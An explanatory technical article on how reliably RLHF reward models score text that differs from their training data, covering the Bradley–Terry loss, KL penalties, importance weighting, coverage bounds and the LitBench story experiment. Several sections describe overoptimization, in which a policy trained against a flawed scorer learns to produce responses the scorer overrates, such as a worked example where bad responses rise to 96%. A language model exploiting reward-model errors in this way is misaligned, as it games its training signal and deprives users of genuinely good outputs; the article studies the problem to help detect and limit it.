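# Reward model reliability when model outputs drift away from human-written training data

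## What a reward model learns and how the text it scores changes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how much people would like the response. Companies that train chatbots use it in place of human judges because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected about 60,000 human choices between summaries. The reward model trained on those choices then scored two million new summaries.

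Reward modeling is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers usually repeat: collect human feedback on responses, fit a reward model to that feedback, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the *policy*.

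The problem arises in the last step because the reward model has learned from a fixed set of responses that people compared earlier, while the policy changes with every update. After enough updates, the policy may write text unlike anything in that set.

### From a ranked pair to a score

The training data consist of *preference pairs*: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the preferred one. To build a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model that could already summarize and added one layer on top, with random starting weights. That layer turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number, the score $r$. The labels contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton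 Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A scores 5 and response B scores 3, the gap is 2 and the model's predicted probability that people prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

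Training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the model scores A 2 points higher than B. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler also chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected, so it is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore barely change the model.

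The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 105 and 103 give the same preference probability, 0.88, as 5 and 3 or −1 and −3. The offset can differ between prompts because each comparison in the training data is between responses to the same prompt. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues set the average to 0 and the variance to 1 on responses from the starting model. Setting the variance also rescales the differences between scores, so a difference of 2 may no longer correspond to a probability of 0.88.

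The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that human preferences have many dimensions and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Labelers also disagree with one another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The reward model learns to predict a particular group's choices, including the noise in them.

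A network with a number at the end is a *scalar* reward model. Two other forms are common:

- A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, train some that output only "A" or "B" and others that write out their reasoning before the verdict.
- An *implicit* reward model has no separate network. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, and Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, give the score it implies: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. A response scores well if DPO made it more likely than it was under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale.

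### The training loop and best-of-n

In each round of training with a reward model, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. The training algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round samples from the changed policy.

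Left alone, this loop can push the policy a very long way in search of score, so developers subtract a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained on

$$\text{penalized reward} = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\rho$ the model it started from. If the policy has made a response 20 times more likely than it was at the start, the difference in brackets is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the response loses 0.15 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, that difference is the *KL divergence*, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved, and the subtracted term is the *KL penalty*. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to what the reward model saw in training.

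How close the trained policy stays to the starting policy depends on $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. Three of their runs, with the same starting policy and reward model, ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 with a $\beta$ of 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05. A divergence of 19 means that the trained policy makes its own typical summary, which is under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 180 million times more likely than the starting policy did. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. It also measures distance from the starting policy, not from the reward model's training data. If those data came from another model or from people, a policy with a KL divergence of zero can already be writing text the reward model has never seen.

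*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to use the scores. The developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The KL divergence between the two is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO at equal average reward and found that labelers rated the summaries about equally, although the PPO policy had moved further by KL divergence. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods, which matters for measuring *overoptimization*, training past the point where a rising score still means better text.

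### Who wrote the responses

"Human preference data" can mean that people chose between the responses (*human-labeled*) or that people wrote them (*human-written*). Readers can easily assume that a human-labeled dataset is also human-written.

The confusion matters most for HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts and picked the better response (or the more harmful one, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior), but language models wrote all the responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the samples the same way. Stanford's description of its Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contrasts it with HH-RLHF on this point, since SHP contains comments that people wrote on Reddit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) also uses Reddit, pairing short stories that answer the same writing prompt.

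| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Where the label comes from | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit commenters | Reddit votes and posting times | 385,000 |
| LitBench (training set) | Reddit story writers | Reddit votes and posting times | 43,827 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers' choices | about 162,000 |
| TL;DR summaries | Reddit posters and OpenAI's models | Hired labelers' choices | 64,709 |

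Both human-written datasets infer preferences from votes instead of asking people to compare two responses. SHP counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment and still has a higher score, because the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. LitBench applies the same rule to stories, and drops stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes are within 25% of each other. Stanford warns that Reddit scores are public and influence later voters, so the inferred preferences may differ from what independent votes would show.

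The data for Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model contain 64,709 TL;DR comparisons (the name is internet shorthand for a summary). Of these, 28,242, or 44%, pair the original poster's own summary with a model's. The rest pair two model summaries, and none pairs two human-written ones.

Labels can also come from a machine. Raychev and colleagues trained a large model on LitBench's vote-based labels, had it relabel other pairs of Reddit stories, and trained smaller reward models on the results. Those smaller models learned from machine-made labels on human-written text, whereas HH-RLHF has human labels on model-written text. Model-written responses have an economic advantage. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) note in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that a model can generate candidate responses with little effort, while human labels are slow and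 expensive to collect. A reward model trained purely on human writing is therefore somewhat unusual, but it is useful to study because it processes no machine-written text until it scores a policy's outputs.

A reward model can also be trained on machine-written text and then used to score human-written text. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on two human-written answers about how US presidential elections work. It strongly preferred a fluent, detailed answer with subtle errors, including a wrong count of the electors, to one that admitted ignorance. They suspect this happened partly because the model had trained only on machine-written responses. That may be right, but the labels could also explain it. The same paper reports that crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with dead links, so a reward model that accurately learned their preferences might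 make this mistake no matter who wrote the text.

### Two gaps

Lin and colleagues separate two ways in which the inputs to a reward model can change. In *prompt shift*, the questions change, as when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In *response shift*, the prompts keep the same distribution but the answers come from a different source. Response shift seems more damaging, at least in one translation experiment. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that foreign-language prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy by 2 points, while foreign-language responses lowered it by nearly 7.

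The policy's drift during training is a response shift, and so is a change from human to machine authorship. They are still separate gaps:

1. **From human-written to model-written text.** A reward model trained on Reddit stories meets this gap the first time it scores a language model's story, before any optimization has happened.
2. **From an early policy's text to a later policy's text.** This gap opens during training, even if every response in the reward model's data came from a machine. It can also widen as training goes on, because the policy moves in whatever direction the reward model scores highly.

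Evidence about one gap does not necessarily apply to the other. A reward model might rank ordinary machine-written stories well but fail on the unusual ones a policy produces after being trained on its scores for thousands of updates.

The second gap dates back to the start of RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues collected their first labels on responses from the starting model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so their reward model was trained on model-written text from the beginning. They still warned that a policy very different from the starting model would subject the reward model to "a large distributional shift". To address this, they kept sampling from the policy as it trained, sent the samples to labelers, and refit the reward model 19 more times during the run. They scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of training.

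For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with the refreshed reward model 71% of the time over one whose reward model had seen only the starting model's text. Refreshing made almost no difference (50% and 52%) for continuing a passage in a positive or a descriptive style, where 5,000 labels were enough. So the gap between the text a reward model learned from and the text it scores does not always do much harm, and it may matter less when the target is easy. The 71% also calls for some caution, because the final judges came from the same labeling company as the training labels, and the researchers agreed with those labelers on only 46% of four-way choices between summaries. The researchers describe the resulting models as "smart copiers" that mostly lift whole sentences from the post.

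Later projects used the same idea on different schedules. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons involving only human summaries and summaries from one early model. The data for their last reward model included 8,665 comparisons between pairs of summaries from the same PPO-trained policy. Bai and colleagues updated the policy and the reward model about once a week. Responses sampled from the current policy are called *on-policy*, though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for text from the current family of models. Lambert thinks such data are important for RLHF but adds that the need for them "is not well documented".

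The experiment by Raychev and colleagues contains both gaps. They train small reward models on pairs of human-written stories, then use them, without refitting, to judge new pairs from a policy that changes throughout training. They check each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of human stories, and state explicitly that agreement on those pairs is a different measurement from agreement on the policy's later pairs.

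## What covariate-shift theory guarantees and what it does not

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy as a single figure, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This figure is an average over the test pairs, so it can change when a policy writes a different mix of text, even if the reward model stays the same.

Statisticians call the simplest case *covariate shift*. Let $x$ be a prompt with two responses, and $y$ the label that marks the preferred one. Under covariate shift, the frequency of each $x$ changes from $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ to $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, but $p(y|x)$, the probability that people prefer a given response in the pair, stays the same. A change in $p(y|x)$ is called *conditional shift*. Response shift can involve either or both.

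### Reusing the old labels

Under covariate shift, labels on old pairs can measure the error on new ones. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be any loss, for example 1 when the reward model picks the wrong response and 0 when it picks the right one. Write out the average loss on the new pairs, then multiply and divide by $p_{\text{old}}(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\sum_y p(y|x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\sum_y p(y|x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

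The weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, or *density ratio*, is how many times more likely a pair is under the new distribution than under the old one. Using these weights is called importance weighting.

Suppose that 90% of the training pairs are plain text and 10% are polished text. The reward model picks the preferred response in 80% of the plain pairs and 55% of the polished ones, so its average accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 55% = 77.5%. If the policy shifts the mix to 10% plain and 90% polished, average accuracy falls to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 55% = 57.5%, although accuracy on each kind of text is unchanged. The importance weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for plain pairs and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for polished ones. Applying them to the old data gives 0.9 × 1/9 × 80% + 0.1 × 9 × 55% = 57.5%, so the new accuracy can be calculated without labeling any new pairs.

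Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the identity in Theorem 6 of *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for language models that judge answers and report the probability that each answer is correct. A developer can correct these probabilities by fitting a function $g$ that maps each one to a better estimate. The theorem holds for any $g$ and any loss with a finite average, so the $g$ that minimizes the weighted loss on old data also minimizes the loss on new data. The judge's score must be a fixed function of $x$, which includes the random seed if the judge uses one.

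### When the conditions fail for preferences

The derivation assumes *unchanged labels*, meaning that $p(y|x)$ is the same for the old data and the policy's outputs. It also assumes *overlapping support*, because the ratio divides by zero if the policy can produce a pair that has no chance of appearing in the old data.

When a reward model is trained on Reddit votes and then checked by hired labelers, there is a conditional shift as well as new text, because the two groups may judge the same pair differently. Labels also change when they depend on something outside $x$, such as the public scores that influence Reddit voters. Even the same labelers' judgments could drift, perhaps because they tire of a polished style after reading hundreds of examples.

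The plain-and-polished example sorts all text into two kinds, so it also implicitly assumes that accuracy on the policy's polished text is the same 55% as on the polished text in the training data. If the policy's polished text contains more well-hidden factual errors, the true accuracy may be lower, and no weighting of the two categories will show it.

The two gaps differ in overlap and in how easily the density ratio can be computed. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so an early and a later version of a policy formally overlap, as long as the developer samples without cutting off unlikely tokens. The density ratio of a response is also easy to compute from the two models' probabilities, and the KL penalty already uses its logarithm. But nobody can compute the probability that a Reddit user would have written a particular story, so developers have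 to estimate the ratio between human-written and model-written text, usually by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier trains on equal amounts of human-written and model-written text and gives a text probability $c$ of being model-written, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. A text with $c = 0.9$ gets a weight of 9.

If a classifier can separate old text from new almost perfectly, hardly any of the old text resembles the new text, so there is little to reweight.

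### How much the old labels are worth

Reweighting removes the bias but adds noise, because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the average. The standard measure of this cost is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the 1,000 labeled pairs include 900 plain pairs, each with a weight of 1/9, and 100 polished pairs, each with a weight of 9. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123. The reweighted estimate of 57.5% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 1.6 points if the 1,000 labels were on new pairs. Nearly all the information comes from the 100 polished pairs, so labeling more plain text would hardly help.

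For large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]$. The average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]$, equals $1 + \chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* between the new and old distributions. Here the average is 8.1.

The effective sample size is even smaller if the two responses in a pair vary independently. The density ratio of the pair is then the product of the two responses' ratios, so the average squared weight for the pair is the square of its value for a single response. If each response had a 10% chance of being polished in the old data and a 90% chance in the new, $1 + \chi^2$ would be about 66, and 1,000 labeled pairs would have an effective sample size of about 15.

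A high effective sample size doesn't show that the old data overlap with the new, because it is computed only from the old texts. If every old text gets roughly the same tiny weight, rescaling turns all the weights into roughly 1, and the effective sample size is close to its maximum. When Afrin and Shihab moved judges between ordinary language tasks, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, even though a classifier could separate the old text from the new almost perfectly.

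### A bound without density ratios

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid density ratios and don't assume unchanged labels. They consider a class $H$ of classifiers, which for a reward model would be all the ways its network could choose between two responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

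$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

- $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the error on the old distribution, which held-out labels measure.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the two distributions look to this class. Take any two classifiers in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on old text and on new text. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any two of them produce, estimated from unlabeled samples.
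- The square root allows for estimating that divergence from only $m'$ samples of each kind. The number $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, on old plus new text, that any single classifier in the class can reach. If people judge new text by different rules, $\lambda$ is large.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. On new text, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ higher on new text than on old. On old text, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

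The bound can easily be too loose to be useful. In the plain-and-polished example, the old error is 22.5%. If the class contains two classifiers that agree on all plain pairs and disagree on all polished ones, they disagree on 10% of the old pairs and 90% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 0.8. The bound on the new error is then 102.5% before adding $\lambda$, while the true new error is 42.5%.

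The sampling term and $\lambda$ also limit the bound's usefulness. For the sampling term to fall to 0.1 with a VC dimension of only 1,000, the developer would need roughly 60 million unlabeled samples from each distribution, and reward models built on large networks have a far higher VC dimension. Noisy labels count toward $\lambda$ twice, once for each distribution, so if labelers disagree so much that no rule can beat 75% accuracy on either, $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. The developer also can't measure $\lambda$ without labels on new text. The bound is probably most useful as a list of what can go wrong: high error to begin with, new text that differs from the training text in ways the model can detect, and people who judge the new text differently.

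### Coverage in preference learning

The bound also takes the new distribution as given, but in RLHF the reward model helps create it, since the policy moves toward responses that score well. Theorists who study this case ask about *coverage*, the degree to which the training data contain the kinds of response the policy produces.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, start from the weighting identity. Let $e(x)$ be the difference between the learned and the true reward, where $x$ is now a prompt with a single response. The average of $e$ under the policy equals the average of $w \cdot e$ on the training distribution, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

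$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}$$

If a policy changed its share of polished responses from 10% to 90%, the first factor would be $\sqrt{8.1}$, or about 2.8. A typical reward error of 0.1 on the training distribution could then become an average error of up to 0.28 on the policy's text. Tang and colleagues also show that the first factor is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for responses, so a developer can check separately whether the prompts or the responses have shifted.

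Preference labels record only choices, so they usually don't determine the training error in this formula. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version for score *differences*, which preference data do determine. It has the same form, with the training error multiplied by the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence, up to constants.

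All of these bounds treat each response as a separate object, so a response that never appears in the old data has no coverage at all. That is too pessimistic if the reward model can generalize. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi$ and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A labeled pair then carries information about the features on which its two responses differ. They measure coverage by

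$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\text{policy's response})]\big\|$$

where $\Sigma$ averages, over the labeled pairs, the feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. The number is large when the policy's responses are strong in features that rarely differed within the labeled pairs. Suppose that people care only about accuracy and relevance, and that both varied widely in the plain pairs. Then the data cover polished text even if they contain none of it.

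*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that when feature coverage is good, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much feedback halves it. However, Zhu and colleagues assume known, fixed features, while a real reward model learns its features from the same data whose coverage is in question. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

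### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Developers usually track KL divergence, but it can stay small even when some density ratios are very large, because it uses their logarithm. The table shows this for two hypothetical policies. In each, 1% of responses are of a kind that the starting policy almost never wrote. The first row of the table repeats the change from 10% to 90% polished text for comparison.

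| Share before | Share after | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | $1+\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 1.76 | 8.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 101 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 | 100,001 |

The policy in the second row has a KL divergence more than 20 times smaller than the first row's, but its largest density ratio is over 1,000 times bigger. In theory, 1,000 old labels give this policy an effective sample size of about 10. But a sample of 1,000 old responses would almost certainly contain none of the rare kind, so the effective sample size computed from it would be close to 1,000.

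A KL penalty therefore allows very large ratios. Huang and colleagues show that when rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times more likely than before. Adding the chi-squared divergence to the penalty lowers this limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11, up to constant factors.

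A *large* KL divergence does prove that coverage is poor. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) includes the inequality $\text{KL} \le \ln(1+\chi^2)$, so $n$ labeled responses from the starting policy are worth at most $n \cdot e^{-\text{KL}}$ from the new policy. Of the three summarization runs by Stiennon and colleagues, the one that moved least ended at a KL divergence of 3.8, where 1,000 labeled responses would be worth at most 22. At the next run's 9.4, they would be worth less than one. So although the density ratios between two policies are easy to compute, importance weighting can't correct for the drift that ordinary RLHF training produces.

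If the true reward has a fixed range, a small KL divergence still limits how much the average reward can change. In the table's second row, responses of the new kind are only 1% of the total, so even if all of them are terrible, they can lower the average reward by only about 1% of its range. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ times the range. That limit is 20% of the range for a divergence of 0.08, but it reaches 100% at a divergence of 2, which all three summarization runs had passed.

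### Low error and high regret

Coverage matters because optimization can turn a rare error into a common one. Theorists measure the result as *regret*, the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best policy that training could have produced using the true reward.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A small fraction $\epsilon$ of the starting policy's responses are bad, with a true reward of −1, and the rest are good, with a true reward of 0. The scorer gives good responses 0 and bad ones $\gamma > 0$. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's text is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, which is tiny when $\epsilon$ is tiny. Training against the scorer with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a bad response by $e^{\gamma/\beta}$.

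If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, the mean squared error is 0.004, and the scorer ranks the wrong response higher in only 0.2% of random pairs, or about two in a test set of 1,000 pairs. The trained policy writes bad responses 13% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound. Regret is at most the product of three terms: $1/(2\beta)$, the variance of the scorer's error on the labeled distribution, and the largest density ratio along a path of policies from the one trained on the scorer to the one trained on the true reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the largest ratio in the example is 957 and the bound is 19, while the actual regret, counting the KL penalty, is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it includes the density ratio, which an average error leaves out.

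More labels from the starting policy help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 100 distinct bad responses, and each label corrects the score of only the response that received it. Their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, the policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ still writes bad responses at least 72% of the time even after 70,000 labels. The assumption about labels is harsher than reality, since a neural reward model that learns about one bad response would probably lower the scores of similar ones too.

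In Zhu and colleagues' construction the scorer does generalize, and that is what causes the failure. There are four possible responses, and the true reward is −1 times the first feature, plus 0.1 times the second, plus 0.9 times the third:

| Response | Features | True reward | Labeled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
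| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best response is $a_4$. Labelers never compared it with another response, but it is well covered because $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, and the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of that feature's weight. The only data on the *first* feature come from the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers pick the worse response in that comparison about 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, $a_1$ outscores $a_4$, and a policy that picks the top score chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, losing at least 1 point of reward. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for any $n$.

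This failure persists with unlimited data only because the important comparison appears just once, however large the dataset grows. If it made up even 1% of the pairs, more data would fix the problem. The example still shows that covering the best response isn't sufficient. A policy that relies only on the fitted scores needs coverage of every response it might pick. Zhu and colleagues avoid the failure by discounting poorly covered responses, an approach called *pessimism*.

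A KL penalty doesn't guarantee safety even when a decent, familiar response is available. In an example by Huang and colleagues, the starting policy writes a decent response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$. One of them is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses. With $n = 100$ labeled pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Two reward models then fit the labels equally well, one that scores the rare responses correctly and one that swaps their scores. If training produces the swapped one, a policy trained on it with $\beta = 0.05$ writes the rare worthless response 99.5% of the time. Always giving the familiar response would have earned 0.5.

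More data of the same kind can also fail to help for another reason. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets overoptimization as covariate shift combined with *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the reward model's weights matches the true reward everywhere. Training then settles on the weights that best fit the text it sees most often, and a different mix of text would need different weights. Even with unlimited preference data from the starting policy, RLHF may never reach the best policy. The remedy for a reward model that is only 55% accurate on polished pairs therefore depends on the cause. If the model has seen too few of these pairs, more data from the old mix will eventually help, but if it is too simple to fit both kinds of text, the developer has to change the mix or the model.

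### What unlabeled text cannot settle

Labels cost much more than new text from a policy, so correcting a reward model with unlabeled text alone would save money. Afrin and Shihab prove that without assumptions, this can't be guaranteed to work for calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They show in Proposition 5 that any procedure using labeled old data and unlabeled new data has a calibration error of at least 0.25 for at least one possible labeling of the new data.

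The proof uses two hypothetical worlds. In both, the new data consist of one repeated pair, always with the same score. People prefer the first response 25% of the time in world A and 75% of the time in world B. The old labeled data and the unlabeled text are identical in both worlds, so the procedure must output the same probability $q$ in both. Its error is $|q - 0.25|$ in world A and $|q - 0.75|$ in world B. Because 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.5 apart, at least one of the errors is 0.25 or more. Choosing $q = 0.5$ makes both errors exactly 0.25.

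Importance weighting avoids this result by assuming that the repeated pair also appears in the old data and that people still judge it as before. The old labels are then enough to determine which world is the real one. If either assumption fails, nothing in the data can settle the question. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) similarly concludes that accuracy on new data cannot be estimated without assumptions about the shift, but that covariate shift with overlapping support is enough to identify it. It also proves that no single method works for every kind of shift.

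When the assumptions hold, unlabeled text is very useful. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that reweighting gives approximately calibrated probabilities under covariate shift if the density ratio is known. If the ratio has to be estimated, a good enough estimate still gives calibration in the limit of large samples. The paper's simulations estimate the ratio from unlabeled new data.

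When a correction fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong. Afrin and Shihab list four possible causes: people judge the new text differently, the old data don't overlap with the new, the estimated density ratios are wrong, or there are too few labels. A few labels on the new text can quickly confirm or rule out some of these causes. In the two-world example, a majority vote over 15 labels would pick the right world 98% of the time.

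## How accurately reward models trained on human writing judge model writing

The most reliable way to measure a reward model's accuracy on model-written text is to collect new labels on that text. Few researchers have done this for a reward model trained only on human writing. The main exception is LitBench, the set of Reddit story pairs with labels inferred from votes.

### The LitBench experiment

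Fein and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of older stories and tested them on 2,480 pairs posted from 2023 on. Stories with more votes tended to be longer, so the researchers removed pairs until the shorter story had more votes as often as the longer one. Their best reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, picked the story with more votes in 78% of the test pairs. They also tested *zero-shot judges*, language models that choose between two stories without training on the votes. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56–60%.

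The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts and ranked the stories with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers, from a pool of 46 in the US and UK, compared the reward model's top story with its bottom one. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge.

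Fein and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit votes generalizes to new stories by language models, although they say the roughly 40% disagreement leaves a lot of room for improvement. The result suggests that the reward model learned something about stories that doesn't depend on a human having written them. However, the top and bottom of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to rank. Excluding the 2% of cases with no choice, the workers agreed with the reward model 58% of the time, 8 points better than chance, compared with 28 points better on human-written pairs.

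The 8-point advantage over chance is also quite uncertain. If the roughly 460 judgments were all independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points. But workers who read the same two stories don't provide independent evidence about the reward model's rankings. If they always agreed with one another, there would effectively be only 40 observations, and the standard error would be 7.8 points. The advantage is therefore between 1 and 3.5 standard errors.

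The comparison with Claude favors the reward model, because the workers saw only the stories that the reward model ranked furthest apart. Claude might have beaten chance if it had picked its own best and worst story for each prompt.

The 78% and 57% figures measure different things, so the drop between them may not mean that the reward model is less accurate on model-written text. The 78% measures agreement with Reddit scores, which add up the votes of many readers, on a test set that leaves out pairs with close scores. The 57% measures agreement with single choices by paid workers. Suppose the reward model still picks the better of two generated stories 78% of the time, and a single worker picks the better one 65% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 0.78 × 0.65 + 0.22 × 0.35 = 58% of cases. This is close to the observed 57%, so the workers' choices are compatible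 with no loss of accuracy.

The generated stories may also vary less in quality than the Reddit stories, because many different people wrote the Reddit stories, while the generated ones are repeated attempts by the same two language models. Comparing the top story of 64 with the bottom one should widen the gap in quality, but picking the top story is best-of-n sampling, so some stories may rank first because of scoring errors. We can't tell from the percentages which of these effects is largest.

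### From Reddit comments to assistant answers

Human-written data did much worse in a study of helpful answers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the results of spending a fixed budget on human or machine-made preference data. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. A language model then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

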